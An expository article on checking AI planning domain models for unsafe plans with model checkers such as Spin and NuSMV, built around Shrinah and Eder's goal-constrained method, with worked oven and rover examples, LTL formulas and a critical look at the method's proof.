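# Checking that an AI planning domain model allows only safe plans: goal-constrained verification with model checkers

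## Planning models, safety properties and model checkers

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. The program that finds the sequence, called a planner, relies entirely on the information it is given. Its main input is a domain model, which formally describes the available actions, the conditions under which each can happen and the changes each makes. Space missions, search and rescue, and logistics all use planning systems. A mistake in the domain model is hard to catch because even a planner that works correctly can then return a plan that reaches the goal through an unsafe state.

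Goal-constrained verification checks whether a planning domain model allows unsafe plans before the model is used. In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) proposed giving the domain model to a model checker, a program that searches all runs of a finite model for one that breaks a stated property. The model checker looks only for a run that violates a safety requirement before or upon first reaching the planner's goal.

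The paper comes from *Verification of Planning-based Autonomous Systems*, a University of Bristol project with the oil-services company Schlumberger, which is developing systems that drill wells on their own or alongside people. Wells have few sensors, and bringing the equipment into a safe state after something goes wrong often takes a non-trivial sequence of steps.

### Actions, problems and plans

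The standard language for domain models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it in 1998, mainly so that planners could compete on the same tasks at the International Planning Competition. A PDDL task consists of a domain description, which contains what all problems of a kind share, chiefly the actions, and a problem description, which adds the objects, the starting situation and the goal. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020), a paper on a logic for planning, lists this split among the language's notable design decisions. Because of this split, a mistake in the domain description carries over to every problem that uses it.

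Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, use the example of a dog to show how actions work. Their predicates, such as in(x, y), have gaps that can be filled with named objects to give facts, such as in(dog, bedroom). Planning researchers call this *grounding*. A state is the set of facts that hold, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. In the state {in(dog, bedroom), hungry(dog), brown(dog)}, the dog is not dirty because dirty(dog) is absent.

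The action move(x, l₁, l₂) has one precondition, in(x, l₁). Its effects add in(x, l₂) and delete in(x, l₁). Grounded as move(dog, bedroom, kitchen), it applies in the state above, and the new state follows from the old one by a simple rule:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The dog is now in the kitchen, still hungry and still brown, because facts outside the action's effects stay the same. If the modeller had forgotten the precondition, a dog in the garden could "move from the bedroom to the kitchen". There would be no in(dog, bedroom) to delete, so the dog would end up in the garden and the kitchen at once, and the planner would not detect the error.

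Grounding can produce a very large number of states. With n objects, a predicate with k arguments gives up to nᵏ facts, so twenty objects and a two-argument predicate such as in(x, y) already make 400. Each fact can be true or false, giving about 10¹²⁰ conceivable states, though most will be unreachable. Grounding also limits what any check can show, because the verification methods for domain models that Shrinah and Eder survey all need a grounded model and a specific initial state, whereas the ungrounded model represents infinitely many problems.

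A planning problem is a triple P = (D, s₀, g) of a domain model D, an initial state s₀ and a goal g. A plan for P is a sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that can be applied in order from s₀ and that ends in a state where g holds. Executing the plan produces a sequence of states S(π) = ⟨s₀, s₁, …, sₙ⟩. Only the last state has to satisfy g, so a plan can pass through unsafe states on the way if the model permits them.

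Hanks and Weld (1995), in *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, describe two properties of a planning algorithm. The algorithm is *sound* if every plan it returns leads to the goal, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Both guarantees are relative to the model, so a sound planner with a wrong model returns plans that are correct according to that model.

### A microwave oven

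Shrinah and Eder explain their method using a model of a microwave oven with a handful of states. In S0 the door is open. The action CloseDoor leads to S1, where the door is closed, and StartOven leads from there to S3, where the goal, Heat, holds. But the model also allows StartOven in S0, while the door is open, and that leads to S2, where Error holds. The safety requirement is that Error never occurs.

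StartOven lacks the precondition that the door is closed, and adding it removes the step from S0 to S2. The fault is easy to see in a model this small, but a similar one would be much harder to spot in a model with dozens of actions and hundreds of facts.

The paper also has a second oven, with different transitions out of the bad and good states. A transition from S2 to S3 lets the oven pass through the error and still heat up. Another leads from S3 to a further state, S4, where Error holds after the oven has heated up.

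Shrinah and Eder adapted their oven from an example model from the Naval Postgraduate School, which cites the textbook *Model Checking* by Clarke, Grumberg and Peled (1999). Other versions differ in details that matter. The lecture slides of the University of Bremen's *Systeme hoher Sicherheit und Qualität* describe a cooker with six states. Anyone who starts it with the door open can afterwards only close and reopen the door, so the cooker can never heat. Planning researchers call such a state a *dead end*, and S2 in the first of Shrinah and Eder's ovens is also one.

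### Eventually, always, until

Writing "Error never occurs" in a form that a program can check requires a notation for statements about sequences of states. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Three of its operators are enough here. F p ("eventually p") is true of a sequence if p holds in at least one of its states. G p ("always p") is true if p holds in all of them. p U q ("p until q") is true if q holds in some state and p holds in every state before that one.

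"Until", written U, is the operator that people get wrong. The formula p U q requires q to hold eventually and p to hold in every state before then. Later states are irrelevant, just as "he waited until the bus came" leaves open what he did next. If q never holds, p U q is false, even if p always holds. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) takes U as the basic operator and derives the other two from it: F q is true U q, and G p is ¬F(¬p), meaning that "not p" never happens.

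The oven's safety requirement is G(¬Error). Here is how some short sequences from the two ovens fare:

| States | F(Heat) | G(¬Error) | ¬Error U Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, S1 | false | true | false |
| S0, S1, S3 | true | true | true |
| S0, S2 | false | false | false |
| S0, S2, S3 | true | false | false |
| S0, S1, S3, S4 | true | false | true |

In the last row, the error comes after Heat first holds. It violates G(¬Error), which forbids errors in every state, but not ¬Error U Heat, which forbids them only before Heat first holds.

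Conventional LTL is interpreted over infinite sequences, but a plan ends. The table therefore treats each sequence as complete, so G requires a condition to hold in every state up to and including the last, and F requires it to hold in at least one of those states. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026) uses the same finite interpretation but applies the operators to a plan's actions rather than its states.

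The mismatch matters little for safety properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) defines this precisely using bad prefixes, which are finite beginnings of a run that violate the property however the run continues. A run satisfies the property if it has no bad prefix. For example, once the oven has passed through S2, G(¬Error) is false whatever happens next. G(¬Error) is the simplest kind of safety property because it only restricts single states. Others can be more complex, such as the same paper's example "whenever p₁ holds, p₂ holds in the next step".

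F(Heat), by contrast, is a liveness property: it requires that something good eventually happens. If the run may go on, no finite beginning can refute it. After S0 and S1 the oven has not heated anything, but it still might. Amjad and colleagues study a three-valued version of LTL made for this situation, in which a formula can be definitely true, definitely false or still open, given what an observer has seen so far.

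### How a model checker searches

A model checker takes a finite graph of states and transitions, plus a formula, and searches for a run through the graph on which the formula fails. For a requirement like G(¬Error), it first tests whether Error holds in the initial state. If not, it tests the states that one action can lead to, then their successors, and so on, recording the states it has visited so that it doesn't test them again. Because the graph is finite, the search ends, either when it finds a state where Error holds or when no new states remain, in which case no run from the initial state reaches Error. Real tools use sophisticated techniques to save memory. Shrinah and Eder ran two such tools, Spin and NuSMV, on their oven models.

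When the search reaches a bad state, the tool returns the path that led there, called a *counterexample*. Counterexamples are a large part of why engineers like model checkers, since a designer can go through the path step by step. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) notes that a counterexample to a safety property is a finite path from an initial state to the bad one, whereas a counterexample to a liveness property has to be infinite, usually a path that enters a loop and stays there.

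The operator U can describe such paths too. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes a counterexample to a safety property in hardware model checking as a finite path that satisfies c U (c ∧ bad), where *bad* marks the violation and c is a side condition that restricts which runs count. The side condition must hold at every step up to and including the violation, so a violation that occurs only after c has failed is not a counterexample.

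On the first oven, the plain search starts at S0, where the two possible actions lead to S1 and S2. Error holds in S2, so the tool returns the one-step path ⟨StartOven⟩.

### Errors in the model and errors elsewhere

A planning-based system can go wrong in several places, and most of them call for a different remedy.

The planner may have a bug. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, built the core of a planner with a machine-checked proof that it is sound and complete. They used it to check Madagascar, a well-regarded planner without such a proof, and found that Madagascar sometimes reported that a problem had no plan of a certain length when it had one. This is a failure of completeness, which makes the planner miss plans but does not produce unsafe ones. The verified program was about ten times slower. As of 2020, according to *Proof-Carrying Plans*, nobody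 had fully verified a mainstream planner.

Plan validators are programs that check whether a candidate plan solves a given problem, so they can catch a faulty plan. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) explains that this adds trust because a validator should be simple software, far easier to inspect than the planner. But a validator tests the plan against the same model that the planner used. If an error in the model lets the oven heat up, a plan that relies on that error is still valid.

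Execution can also fail, even if the plan is right. A component called the executive carries out the plan while a monitor watches. In a well, the equipment may break or the rock may behave unexpectedly.

That leaves the domain model, where people make mistakes that automatic methods cannot yet reliably correct. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, asked language models to repair twelve benchmark domains in which preconditions and effects had been added or removed at random. The tests were action sequences that should work and others that should fail at a particular step. Repairs from the best setting passed 92 percent of the tests on average. An older symbolic method passes all of them by construction, but its repairs matched the true corrections much less closely, scoring 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 for the best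 language model. A domain model can therefore pass every test plan its designer has thought of and still be wrong.

Another limit of test plans, as Sheng and Bercher point out, is that no finite list of them can express a requirement on infinitely many plans. They instead define constraints, including a "universal" one that a model meets if all plans for a given initial state and goal fit a given pattern.

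Shrinah and Eder ask the same kind of question about a safety property instead of a pattern, namely whether every plan that the model allows for a given goal stays safe. Formally, given a problem (D, s₀, g) and a condition p that must always hold, they ask whether S(π) satisfies G(p) for every plan π. (They later exclude plans with superfluous actions.) This question is only about the model, so it assumes that the planner is sound, and checking the model cannot reveal a danger that it does not represent.

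The first oven's model allows only safe plans. ⟨CloseDoor, StartOven⟩ avoids the error, and no plan passes through the error state S2 because Heat can't be reached from there. The second oven's model allows an unsafe plan, since S0, S2, S3 reaches the goal through S2. But a model checker given only G(¬Error) can return the same counterexample for both models, the single step from S0 to S2.

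## The case for checking every reachable state

Shrinah and Eder use the term *unconstrained verification* for giving a model checker only the property G(¬Error), as with the two ovens. The tool looks for any sequence of actions from the initial state that breaks the property, whether or not a planner would accept that sequence as a plan. Engineers had good reasons for checking planning models this way, and had done so for two decades before Shrinah and Eder coined the term to criticise the practice.

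One search covers every goal. A plan for any goal is a run of the model from s₀, so if no run from s₀ reaches a state that violates p, no plan from s₀ violates p either, and nobody has to list the goals beforehand. This matters most for systems that set their own goals. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (Havelund, Groce and colleagues, 2008) describes one such system, NASA's Earth Observer 1 satellite, which photographs the Earth's surface and compares new images with old ones. When it detects a flood or a fire, its software sets a new goal of getting a more detailed picture, and the onboard planner works out how to do it. Engineers can't know all these goals before launch, but if the search finds no violation, that result holds for every one of them, at least for plans that start from s₀.

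A clean result also holds for any planner that takes only steps the model permits, including one that returns long, wasteful plans or has a bug that makes it stop short of the goal. By contrast, engineers who test the model by running the planner see only the plans that planner picks. ASPEN, the planner on Earth Observer 1, explores as little as possible because its job is to find one good plan quickly. Havelund and colleagues point out that if ASPEN returns no plan, one may still exist.

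Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, observe that most errors turn up in the domain models, which are new for each application, while the planning engine stays largely the same. Pecheur, in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, similarly describes NASA's autonomous controllers as a general reasoning engine plus a model of the particular spacecraft. It therefore makes sense to examine the whole model, including the parts that the current goal doesn't use.

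In the first oven, for example, the missing precondition does no harm as long as the goal is Heat. But if a colleague later adds an action that leads from the error state to the heated one, as in the second oven, unsafe plans become possible. The plain search would have exposed the missing precondition before that change.

All of this supports trusting a "safe" verdict. An "unsafe" verdict is weaker, since it shows only that some run of the model violates the safety property.

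### Translating, checking and repairing a model

Havelund and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a small model of a planetary rover. The rover drills a hole and stores the results in a data buffer, then uplinks them to a spacecraft. It starts with 75 units of power and must never have fewer than 10. Drilling uses 70 units and an uplink uses 30, while charging the battery adds 25.

Their program, Map, translates ASPEN's modelling language into Promela, the input language of Spin. Each activity becomes a process with two steps, a start and an end. The start of drilling waits until the buffer is free and empty and there is enough power, then subtracts that power. The end of drilling marks the buffer as full. Spin tries the steps of all the processes in every order that these conditions allow. The translation drops clock time, so the Promela model records the order of events but not how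 long they take.

The team then used Spin to check the claim that no run ever completes an uplink. They wanted the check to fail, because a counterexample would be a run that completes an uplink, and therefore a plan. Spin returned a plan in which the rover uplinked before it had drilled anything, because nothing in the uplink activity required the buffer to contain data. The team added two lines, one requiring a full buffer before the uplink and one marking the buffer as empty afterwards.

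On the second attempt Spin found no counterexample, which here means that no plan exists. The starting 75 units plus 25 from charging exactly cover the 70 for drilling and the 30 for the uplink, which would leave the rover at 0, below its minimum of 10. The team raised the starting power to 85 and the battery's capacity from 100 to 110. This time Spin found a plan that made sense, in which the rover drills, leaving 15 units, then charges to 40 and uplinks, ending on exactly 10.

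So the same procedure caught both a missing condition and a limit that was too tight. According to Havelund and colleagues, the usual alternative was to run ASPEN with various goals and read the resulting plans, perhaps a hundred, by hand.

### From Deep Space 1 to Mars Express

The early work concerned the Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Its planner had its own modelling language, HSTS, in which activities take time. Penix, Pecheur and Havelund (1998) translated a small sample of the planner's model by hand, according to Pecheur's slides, and abstracted away details so that an ordinary finite-state model checker could handle it. They compared three such tools, Spin, SMV and Murphi, and all three could determine whether a plan existed for a given set of goals.

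Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund (2000) kept the timing by translating HSTS into timed automata, which are state graphs with clocks, and checked these with the model checker UPPAAL. Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, in *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning*, report that this work tested whether two conditions could ever hold together, and whether a condition was reachable, either from one chosen initial state or from all of them. The option of starting from all initial states contrasts with Shrinah and Eder's statement that every current method needs a specific one.

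In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) returned to Spin, wrote the planner's input model in Promela and stated formally what a desirable plan looks like. Their paper contains the data-buffer case that Shrinah and Eder later disputed. The same line of work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory produced the translation tool Map, which the team later used on the real model of Earth Observer 1.

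That model has well over 100 activities and runs to about 7,300 lines, which Map turned into about 4,000 lines of Promela. The satellite has two imaging instruments that share one recorder, and the designers feared that one might read from it while the other was writing. The requirement that this never happen is a safety property in the strict sense. The team checked it without reference to any particular goal and found no violation.

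The search, however, did not cover every reachable state. Spin ran in a mode called bit-state hashing, which saves memory by storing only a few bits for each visited state. Two different states can have the same bits, in which case Spin skips the second. One experiment covered 10 million states in 11.6 minutes on a single processor. A larger one covered 2.5 billion states in 2.6 days, or in 8 hours on eight processors. Havelund and colleagues therefore claim only to verify the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", not to prove it. The argument that one search covers all goals requires the search to finish, which it did not do on this mission-sized model.

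*Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes work on MrSPOCK, a planner that drafts three-month schedules for Europe's Mars Express orbiter. Its model consists of timelines instead of actions. One timeline gives the spacecraft's mode, such as science, maintenance or communication, the permitted changes between modes, and how long each mode may last. Other timelines give events outside the planner's control. Rules linking the timelines require science to take place around the lowest point of an orbit, maintenance around the highest, and communication while a ground station is in view. The team used two model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL, to check both the model and the schedules MrSPOCK produced.

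In MrSPOCK, maintenance windows must lie between two and five orbits apart, but a separate solver written for the mission enforces this rule, and the domain model doesn't include it. Checking the domain model alone for that rule would find violations that MrSPOCK never produces and miss any bug in the solver. A clean result for a model needs almost no assumptions about the planner, but only for properties that the model is supposed to guarantee by itself.

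The approach has stayed in use. Bride (2019) presents GRAVITAS, a framework for autonomous systems that uses the model checker PAT to help build plans and to verify that the planning model produces no plans that may lead to undesired events. The paper demonstrates the framework in a simulation for underwater vehicles.

### Actions that take time

Spin's translation of the rover omits durations, and Havelund and colleagues argue that many properties of interest don't need them. Others clearly do. Cimatti and colleagues use a puzzle from the 2014 planning competition in which someone has to mend two fuses in a dark cellar, one at a time. Each repair takes 2 units of time and needs light throughout, and the only match burns for 5. In one valid plan, the mender lights the match at time 2 and starts the repairs at 2.25 and 4.75, so the second ends at 6.75, just before the match goes out at 7.

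Their 2017 paper translates such problems from ANML, a planning language for actions with durations, into an extended form of LTL. The extension adds variables with rational values and lets a formula compare a variable's values in the current and next states. Time can be one of these variables, so a formula can express that the light goes out exactly 5 time units after someone lights the match. The translation covers both the domain model and the goal, and also works for much of PDDL 2.1, the version of PDDL with durations.

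Once a problem is in this form, a modeller can ask whether a given action can ever happen, whether two conditions can hold at once, whether a plan is valid, and whether a partial plan can be completed. These questions can reveal different mistakes. If the modeller had typed 1 instead of 5 for the life of the match, nobody could mend a fuse, and the first question would reveal the error. If the modeller had typed 3, either repair would be possible on its own but not both, because together they need 4 units of light. Checking the actions one at a time would then find nothing wrong, and only a question about the goal would reveal the mistake.

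The search may never end, because rational numbers allow infinitely many possible states and no algorithm can settle every question in this logic. Cimatti and colleagues rely on tools that give correct answers when they finish, but may not finish. For a model with real durations, checking every reachable state therefore means reasoning about infinite sets of states instead of visiting them one by one.

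### Five activities and a buffer for four

Shrinah and Eder take their main example of what goes wrong in practice from Smith and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a planning model would allow plans that waste resources and so miss the mission's science goals.

As Shrinah and Eder retell it, the system has two data-producing activities, two data-consuming activities and a buffer that holds four blocks of data. The planner's goal is to schedule five instances of the data-producing activities. Smith and colleagues gave Spin the property that any returned plan must schedule five such instances.

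Spin found a counterexample in which both data-consuming activities come first, while the buffer is still empty, so they free no space. Four of the five data-producing activities follow and fill the buffer. The run stops there because the fifth has nowhere to put its data and both activities that could have made room have already run.

Shrinah and Eder call this sequence an invalid planning counterexample. They object that no sound planner would return it, because the goal requires five activities and the sequence contains only four. A planner that reached this dead end would backtrack and try another order. A designer who changes the model to rule out the counterexample may add unnecessary restrictions, which can block useful plans or introduce new errors.

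This is clearly right under their definition of a plan, but the property in this case repeats the goal. Any sequence that reaches the goal schedules five data-producing activities and therefore satisfies the property, so a sound planner could not violate it with any model. Nor is it a safety property, since it requires the fifth activity to happen and forbids nothing. The case does show that a model checker without a goal can return sequences that are not plans. It is weaker evidence about requirements like "Error never occurs", which Shrinah and Eder's own method is meant to check.

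The counterexample is also more useful than their verdict suggests, because it shows two activities consuming data from an empty buffer. Havelund and colleagues found the same problem in their rover, which uplinked before it had drilled, and treated it as a mistake in the model. If the designer makes the same repair here, a data-consuming activity can run only when the buffer holds at least one block, so each of the two activities frees some space whenever it runs. The buffer has four places and the activities free at least two more, so there is always eventually room for the fifth block, and the planner can no longer get stuck. The repair also removes some sequences that reach the goal, in which one data-consuming activity runs on an empty buffer and the other makes the room. Those plans were wrong anyway if the real spacecraft can't consume data that doesn't exist, but if doing so is merely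 pointless, for example because a transmission slot can pass unused, the designer has lost a little flexibility. More generally, Havelund and colleagues note that a tightly constrained model is easier to test completely but makes the spacecraft less agile when something unexpected happens.

The strength of the objection also depends on what the planner does when it can't fit everything in. Shrinah and Eder assume that it returns either a full solution or nothing. But a planner for a busy spacecraft could instead drop a request and return the best schedule it has found. Such a planner could return a plan with only four of five activities, which is the kind of wasteful plan that Smith and colleagues were worried about. Shrinah and Eder's account does not establish which kind of planner Smith and colleagues used. Smith and colleagues do list, among the things that engineers must verify, that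 "the automatically generated plans achieve the goals as expected". This suggests that they did not simply assume it, but it does not show that their planner could drop a goal.

Havelund and colleagues knew of the problem, although Shrinah and Eder cite this case as a sign that people who verify planning models had overlooked it. Two of those colleagues, Margaret Smith and Gerard Holzmann, also co-wrote the 2005 paper. Havelund and colleagues warn that a planning model contains runs that lead nowhere, "blind alleys" that are simply part of the search, so anyone who wants to prove something about all runs must "limit the verification to only those executions that achieve some meaningful goal".

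They did this for the rover. The requirement was that no uplink happens without drilling first, and one way to state it is as a conditional on every run: if the run contains an uplink at some point, then it contains a drilling that comes before the uplink. Runs without an uplink satisfy this automatically, so blind alleys raise no alarm. The team found that formula rather complicated and preferred to ask Spin for a run that satisfies

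¬drill U uplink

or "no drilling until an uplink". Only a run that reaches an uplink can satisfy this formula, and Spin found none that did.

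## The case for counting only violations on the way to the goal

Shrinah and Eder's method generalizes the idea behind the rover query, which Havelund and colleagues wrote for a single requirement. Given a planning problem (D, s₀, g) and a condition p that must always hold, the model checker looks for a run that breaks p and also reaches g. It ignores all other violations.

Shrinah and Eder count only violations on the way to the goal because a sound planner would not return a run that never reaches it, the same objection they raised to the data-buffer counterexample. They call such a run a false positive and argue that it does harm even though no plan contains it.

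One harm of counting violations that aren't on the way to the goal is that the designer may change the model to remove them. In a cave-diving model, for instance, a designer who sees a diver run out of air might require two tanks for every swim, which would also rule out safe dives that pick up tanks left along the way.

False alarms can also hide real faults. A model checker usually stops at the first counterexample, and for both ovens that can be the single step from S0 to S2. A designer who has worked out that no plan for heating the first oven contains this step may dismiss it in the second oven too, although there it begins an unsafe plan.

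Shrinah and Eder borrow the remedy from chip design. Engineers who verify one part of a chip have to tell the tool which inputs the rest of the chip can supply, because otherwise it tries impossible inputs and reports bugs that can't occur. In planning, the planner corresponds to the rest of the chip, and the goal determines which sequences of actions it can supply.

This analogy and the data-buffer case from Smith and colleagues are the main evidence that false alarms are a problem in practice. Neither shows how often designers restrict a model needlessly, but the argument for the method doesn't depend on how often that happens. A check of G(¬Error) alone fails on both ovens, even though only one of them allows an unsafe plan.

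### Building the check

The method has four steps. The first is to check that the goal is reachable, which any planner can do by finding a plan. A model checker can do it too, if the user asks it to verify ¬F(g), the claim that the goal never holds. A counterexample is then a plan that reaches the goal. Havelund and colleagues used Spin this way to find plans for their rover.

If no run reaches the goal, there are no plans, so "every plan is safe" is *vacuously* true, meaning that no plan exists to make it false. Suppose a designer repairs StartOven by requiring a closed door but overlooks an old precondition requiring an open one. Nobody can then start the oven, and the rest of the method would declare the model safe, but the reachability check exposes the mistake.

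The next step is to translate the domain model D into the model checker's input language, which gives a model M. In a typical translation, each grounded fact becomes a true-or-false variable, and the initial state s₀ sets the starting values. Each grounded action becomes a transition with a *guard*, the condition that must hold for the transition to happen. At this point the guard is just the action's precondition.

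The third step changes M into a new model, M′, by adding ¬g to every guard. An action can now happen only if its precondition holds and the goal does not. No transition leaves a state where g holds, so every run that reaches the goal stops at its first goal state, as a planner stops searching once it reaches the goal.

Finally, the model checker verifies the following property on M′:

p′ = ¬(F(¬p) ∧ F(g))

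The inner negation, ¬p, describes a state in which the safety condition fails. For the oven, p is ¬Error, so ¬p is Error. F(¬p) means that the condition fails at some point in the run, and F(g) means that the run reaches the goal at some point. Together, they describe an unsafe plan.

The outer negation is needed because a model checker searches for a run that refutes the claim it is given. To search for an unsafe plan, the user must therefore claim that none exists.

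Spin works with descriptions of bad behaviour, known as *never claims*. According to the Promela manual's *never* page, a user who starts from a property the system should have must negate it before turning it into a never claim. Negating p′ removes the outer negation and leaves F(¬p) ∧ F(g), which is the behaviour Spin should detect. Spin has a command-line option that translates a formula into a never claim, but if the user supplies p′ itself as the bad behaviour, Spin will report safe plans as errors.

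### Checking the two ovens

In the second oven model, S2 and S4 are error states and S3 is the goal state. The new guard ¬Heat blocks the step from S3 to S4 but not the steps leading to S3. Shrinah and Eder checked this model with Spin and NuSMV, and both returned the run S0, S2, S3, in which someone starts the oven with the door open and it heats up anyway.

Once the designer makes StartOven require a closed door, S2 becomes unreachable. The only path that heats the oven is now S0, S1, S3, which contains no error, so the model checker finds no counterexample.

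The repaired model also shows why the guard is necessary. Without it, the run S0, S1, S3, S4 would still be possible. Heat holds at one point in this run and Error at another, so the run satisfies F(Error) ∧ F(Heat) and the tool would return it as a counterexample. The formula p′ requires an error and a goal state, but in either order. The designer would then look for another fault on the way to the goal, although the only plan that stops at Heat is safe.

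The first oven passes the check without any repair because the goal can't be reached from its error state. The method therefore gives different results for the two ovens, even though StartOven lacks the same precondition in both.

### Why the verdicts follow

Shrinah and Eder prove that either answer about M′ also holds for the original model M, using two facts about how the models are related.

The guard only removes transitions, so every run of M′ is also a run of M. In the other direction, a plan of M survives in M′ if its only goal state is its last one, because all its actions then start from states where g is false. (Shrinah and Eder state this for all plans, which is too broad, since M′ cuts off any plan that passes through a goal state and continues to another.)

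Suppose first that the model checker returns a counterexample, a run π through states s₀, s₁, and so on. Since π violates p′, it satisfies F(¬p) ∧ F(g), so p fails in some state sᵢ and g holds in some state sⱼ. No transition leaves sⱼ, so it is the last state of the run, and sᵢ can't come after it. The run therefore ends at the goal and violates p there or earlier. It is also a run of M, so the domain model allows an unsafe plan, though possibly one with unnecessary actions.

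Now suppose that the model checker searches all of M′ and finds no counterexample. Then every run π of M′ satisfies p′, which can be rewritten step by step:

π ⊨ ¬(F(¬p) ∧ F(g))

π ⊨ ¬F(g) ∨ ¬F(¬p)

π ⊨ ¬F(g) ∨ G(p)

π ⊨ F(g) ⇒ G(p)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The first rewriting uses the rule that if two things are not both true, at least one of them is false. The second replaces "p never fails" with "p always holds". The last turns "A is false or B is true" into "if A, then B". So if a run of M′ reaches the goal, p holds in all its states. Every plan of M that stops at its first goal state is among these runs, so all such plans are safe.

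The condition F(g) has to stay in the conclusion. An earlier version of Shrinah and Eder's paper omitted it. After establishing that some run reaches the goal, that version concluded that p always holds on all paths. This doesn't follow, because p can still fail on runs that never reach the goal. In the first oven, for example, Heat is reachable and p′ holds, yet the run S0, S2 contains an error. The later version draws only the conditional conclusion. The reachability check guarantees only that this conclusion applies to at least one plan.

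### Before the goal, at the goal and after it

Shrinah and Eder write that p is guaranteed to fail "before" g holds. But their proof allows sᵢ and sⱼ to be the same state, so the check also catches a violation in the goal state itself.

A violation in the goal state itself should count, because that state is part of the plan. In a hypothetical third oven, StartOven with the door open leads straight to a state where Heat and Error both hold. The plan ⟨StartOven⟩ has no error before the goal, but it leaves the oven running with its door open. The model checker returns this plan because F(Error) and F(Heat) are both true of the run.

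A simpler-looking requirement, ¬Error U Heat, would miss this case, because it forbids errors only before Heat first holds. 

Violations after the first goal state never count. If a user later gives the oven a new goal that takes it from S3 to S4, that is a separate planning problem with S3 as its initial state, and it needs its own check.

### The same check on the original model

Changing every guard is not the only way to fix the order of events. The formula can do it instead, so that the model checker can work on the unmodified M:

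¬(¬g U (¬p ∧ F(g)))

Without its outer negation, the formula describes a run in which p fails at or before the first goal state. The part before U ensures that no goal state precedes the violation, and F(g) ensures that the run reaches the goal in the violating state or later.

In the oven run S0, S2, S3, the violation is at S2. Heat doesn't hold in S0, the only earlier state, but holds later, so the run is a counterexample. In S0, S1, S3, S4, the violation is at S4, but Heat already held in S3, so the part before U fails. In S0, S2, the violation is at S2 and no goal state follows, so F(Heat) fails. In the third oven, the error and the goal coincide in the second state. This run is also a counterexample, because F(g) is true of a state where g already holds.

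The two versions of the check always give the same verdict, whatever M allows after the goal. If a run of M breaks the new formula, the violation comes no later than the first goal state, so cutting the run off at that state leaves a run of M′ that breaks p′. Conversely, a run of M′ that breaks p′ is also a run of M, and no goal state comes before its violation, so it breaks the new formula.

An equivalent version without so many negations is

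F(g) ⇒ (p U (p ∧ g))

or "if the run reaches the goal, p holds all the way up to a goal state and in that state too". If p holds up to any goal state, it holds up to the first one, so this is the same requirement. It differs from the simpler ¬Error U Heat in two ways. The extra p on the right covers violations in the goal state, and the condition F(g) on the left excuses runs that never reach the goal.

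With either formula, an engineer can translate the domain model once and change only the formula for each new goal, whereas M′ needs new guards each time.

### A search with one extra bit

An ordinary search through the states can do this check without temporal logic, as long as it records whether p has failed on the way. This works because p′ as a whole is a safety property, even though F(g) by itself is a liveness property. Once a run has contained both a violation and a goal state, nothing later in the run can undo this, so every counterexample is finite.

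One extra bit, v, is enough to record whether p has failed so far. It starts at 1 if p fails in s₀ and 0 otherwise. After each action, v becomes 1 if p fails in the new state, and once it is 1 it stays 1. The search doesn't continue beyond a goal state, and it reports a counterexample when it reaches a state where g holds and v is 1.

On the second oven, the search starts from S0 with v = 0. One action leads to S1 with v = 0 and another to S2 with v = 1. The path through S1 reaches S3 with v = 0 and is a safe plan. The path through S2 reaches S3 with v = 1 and is the counterexample.

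Without the bit, the search could easily miss the unsafe plan, because a model checker doesn't examine the same state twice. If it reached S3 through S1 first, it would ignore the second arrival through S2, even though the two arrivals belong to different plans and only one of them is safe. With the bit, it treats them as two different states.

After the repair, no state with v = 1 is reachable. In the first oven, state S2 with v = 1 remains reachable, but Heat cannot be reached from it, so the search ends without a counterexample.

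The violation bit at most doubles the number of states. If the search examines states in order of their distance from s₀, the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one. The property to check is G(¬(g ∧ v)), "the goal never holds with the violation bit set". It fails only if a state where both g and v hold is reachable, so any tool that can check a condition on every reachable state can verify it.

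### Requirements about order

So far p has been a condition on single states, such as "the door is closed" or "the rover has at least 10 units of power". Some safety requirements instead concern the order of events, such as the rover's requirement that no uplink happen before drilling. No single state shows whether the rover has met this requirement, because an uplink is allowed only if drilling came first.

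Shrinah and Eder define their method for safety properties in general, but in their proof they look for a single state sᵢ in which p fails. Replacing p in p′ with an ordering requirement gives the wrong answer.

The reason is how LTL defines its operators. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum) gives the standard definition, which evaluates formulas on *suffixes*, the parts of a run that remain after removing zero or more states from the beginning. F(ψ) is true of a run if ψ is true of at least one of its suffixes. This matters when ψ is a requirement about order, because the removed states can include the event that should have come first. It makes no difference when ψ is a condition on single states, since only the first state of each suffix is then checked.

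Let φ be the requirement "no b before a", and take a run of two states, with a true only in the first and b only in the second. The run satisfies φ, but the suffix starting at the second state violates it, because that suffix contains b with no earlier a. F(¬φ) is therefore true of a run that satisfies φ.

For the rover, a is drilling and b is an uplink. The plan that Havelund and colleagues finally obtained, in which the rover drills, charges and then uplinks, meets the requirement. But the suffix of that plan that starts at the uplink violates it, because the suffix contains no drilling before the uplink. Every plan that contains an uplink has such a suffix. If the goal is to complete an uplink, a check built on F(¬φ) would therefore reject every rover model that has a plan, even a well-repaired one.

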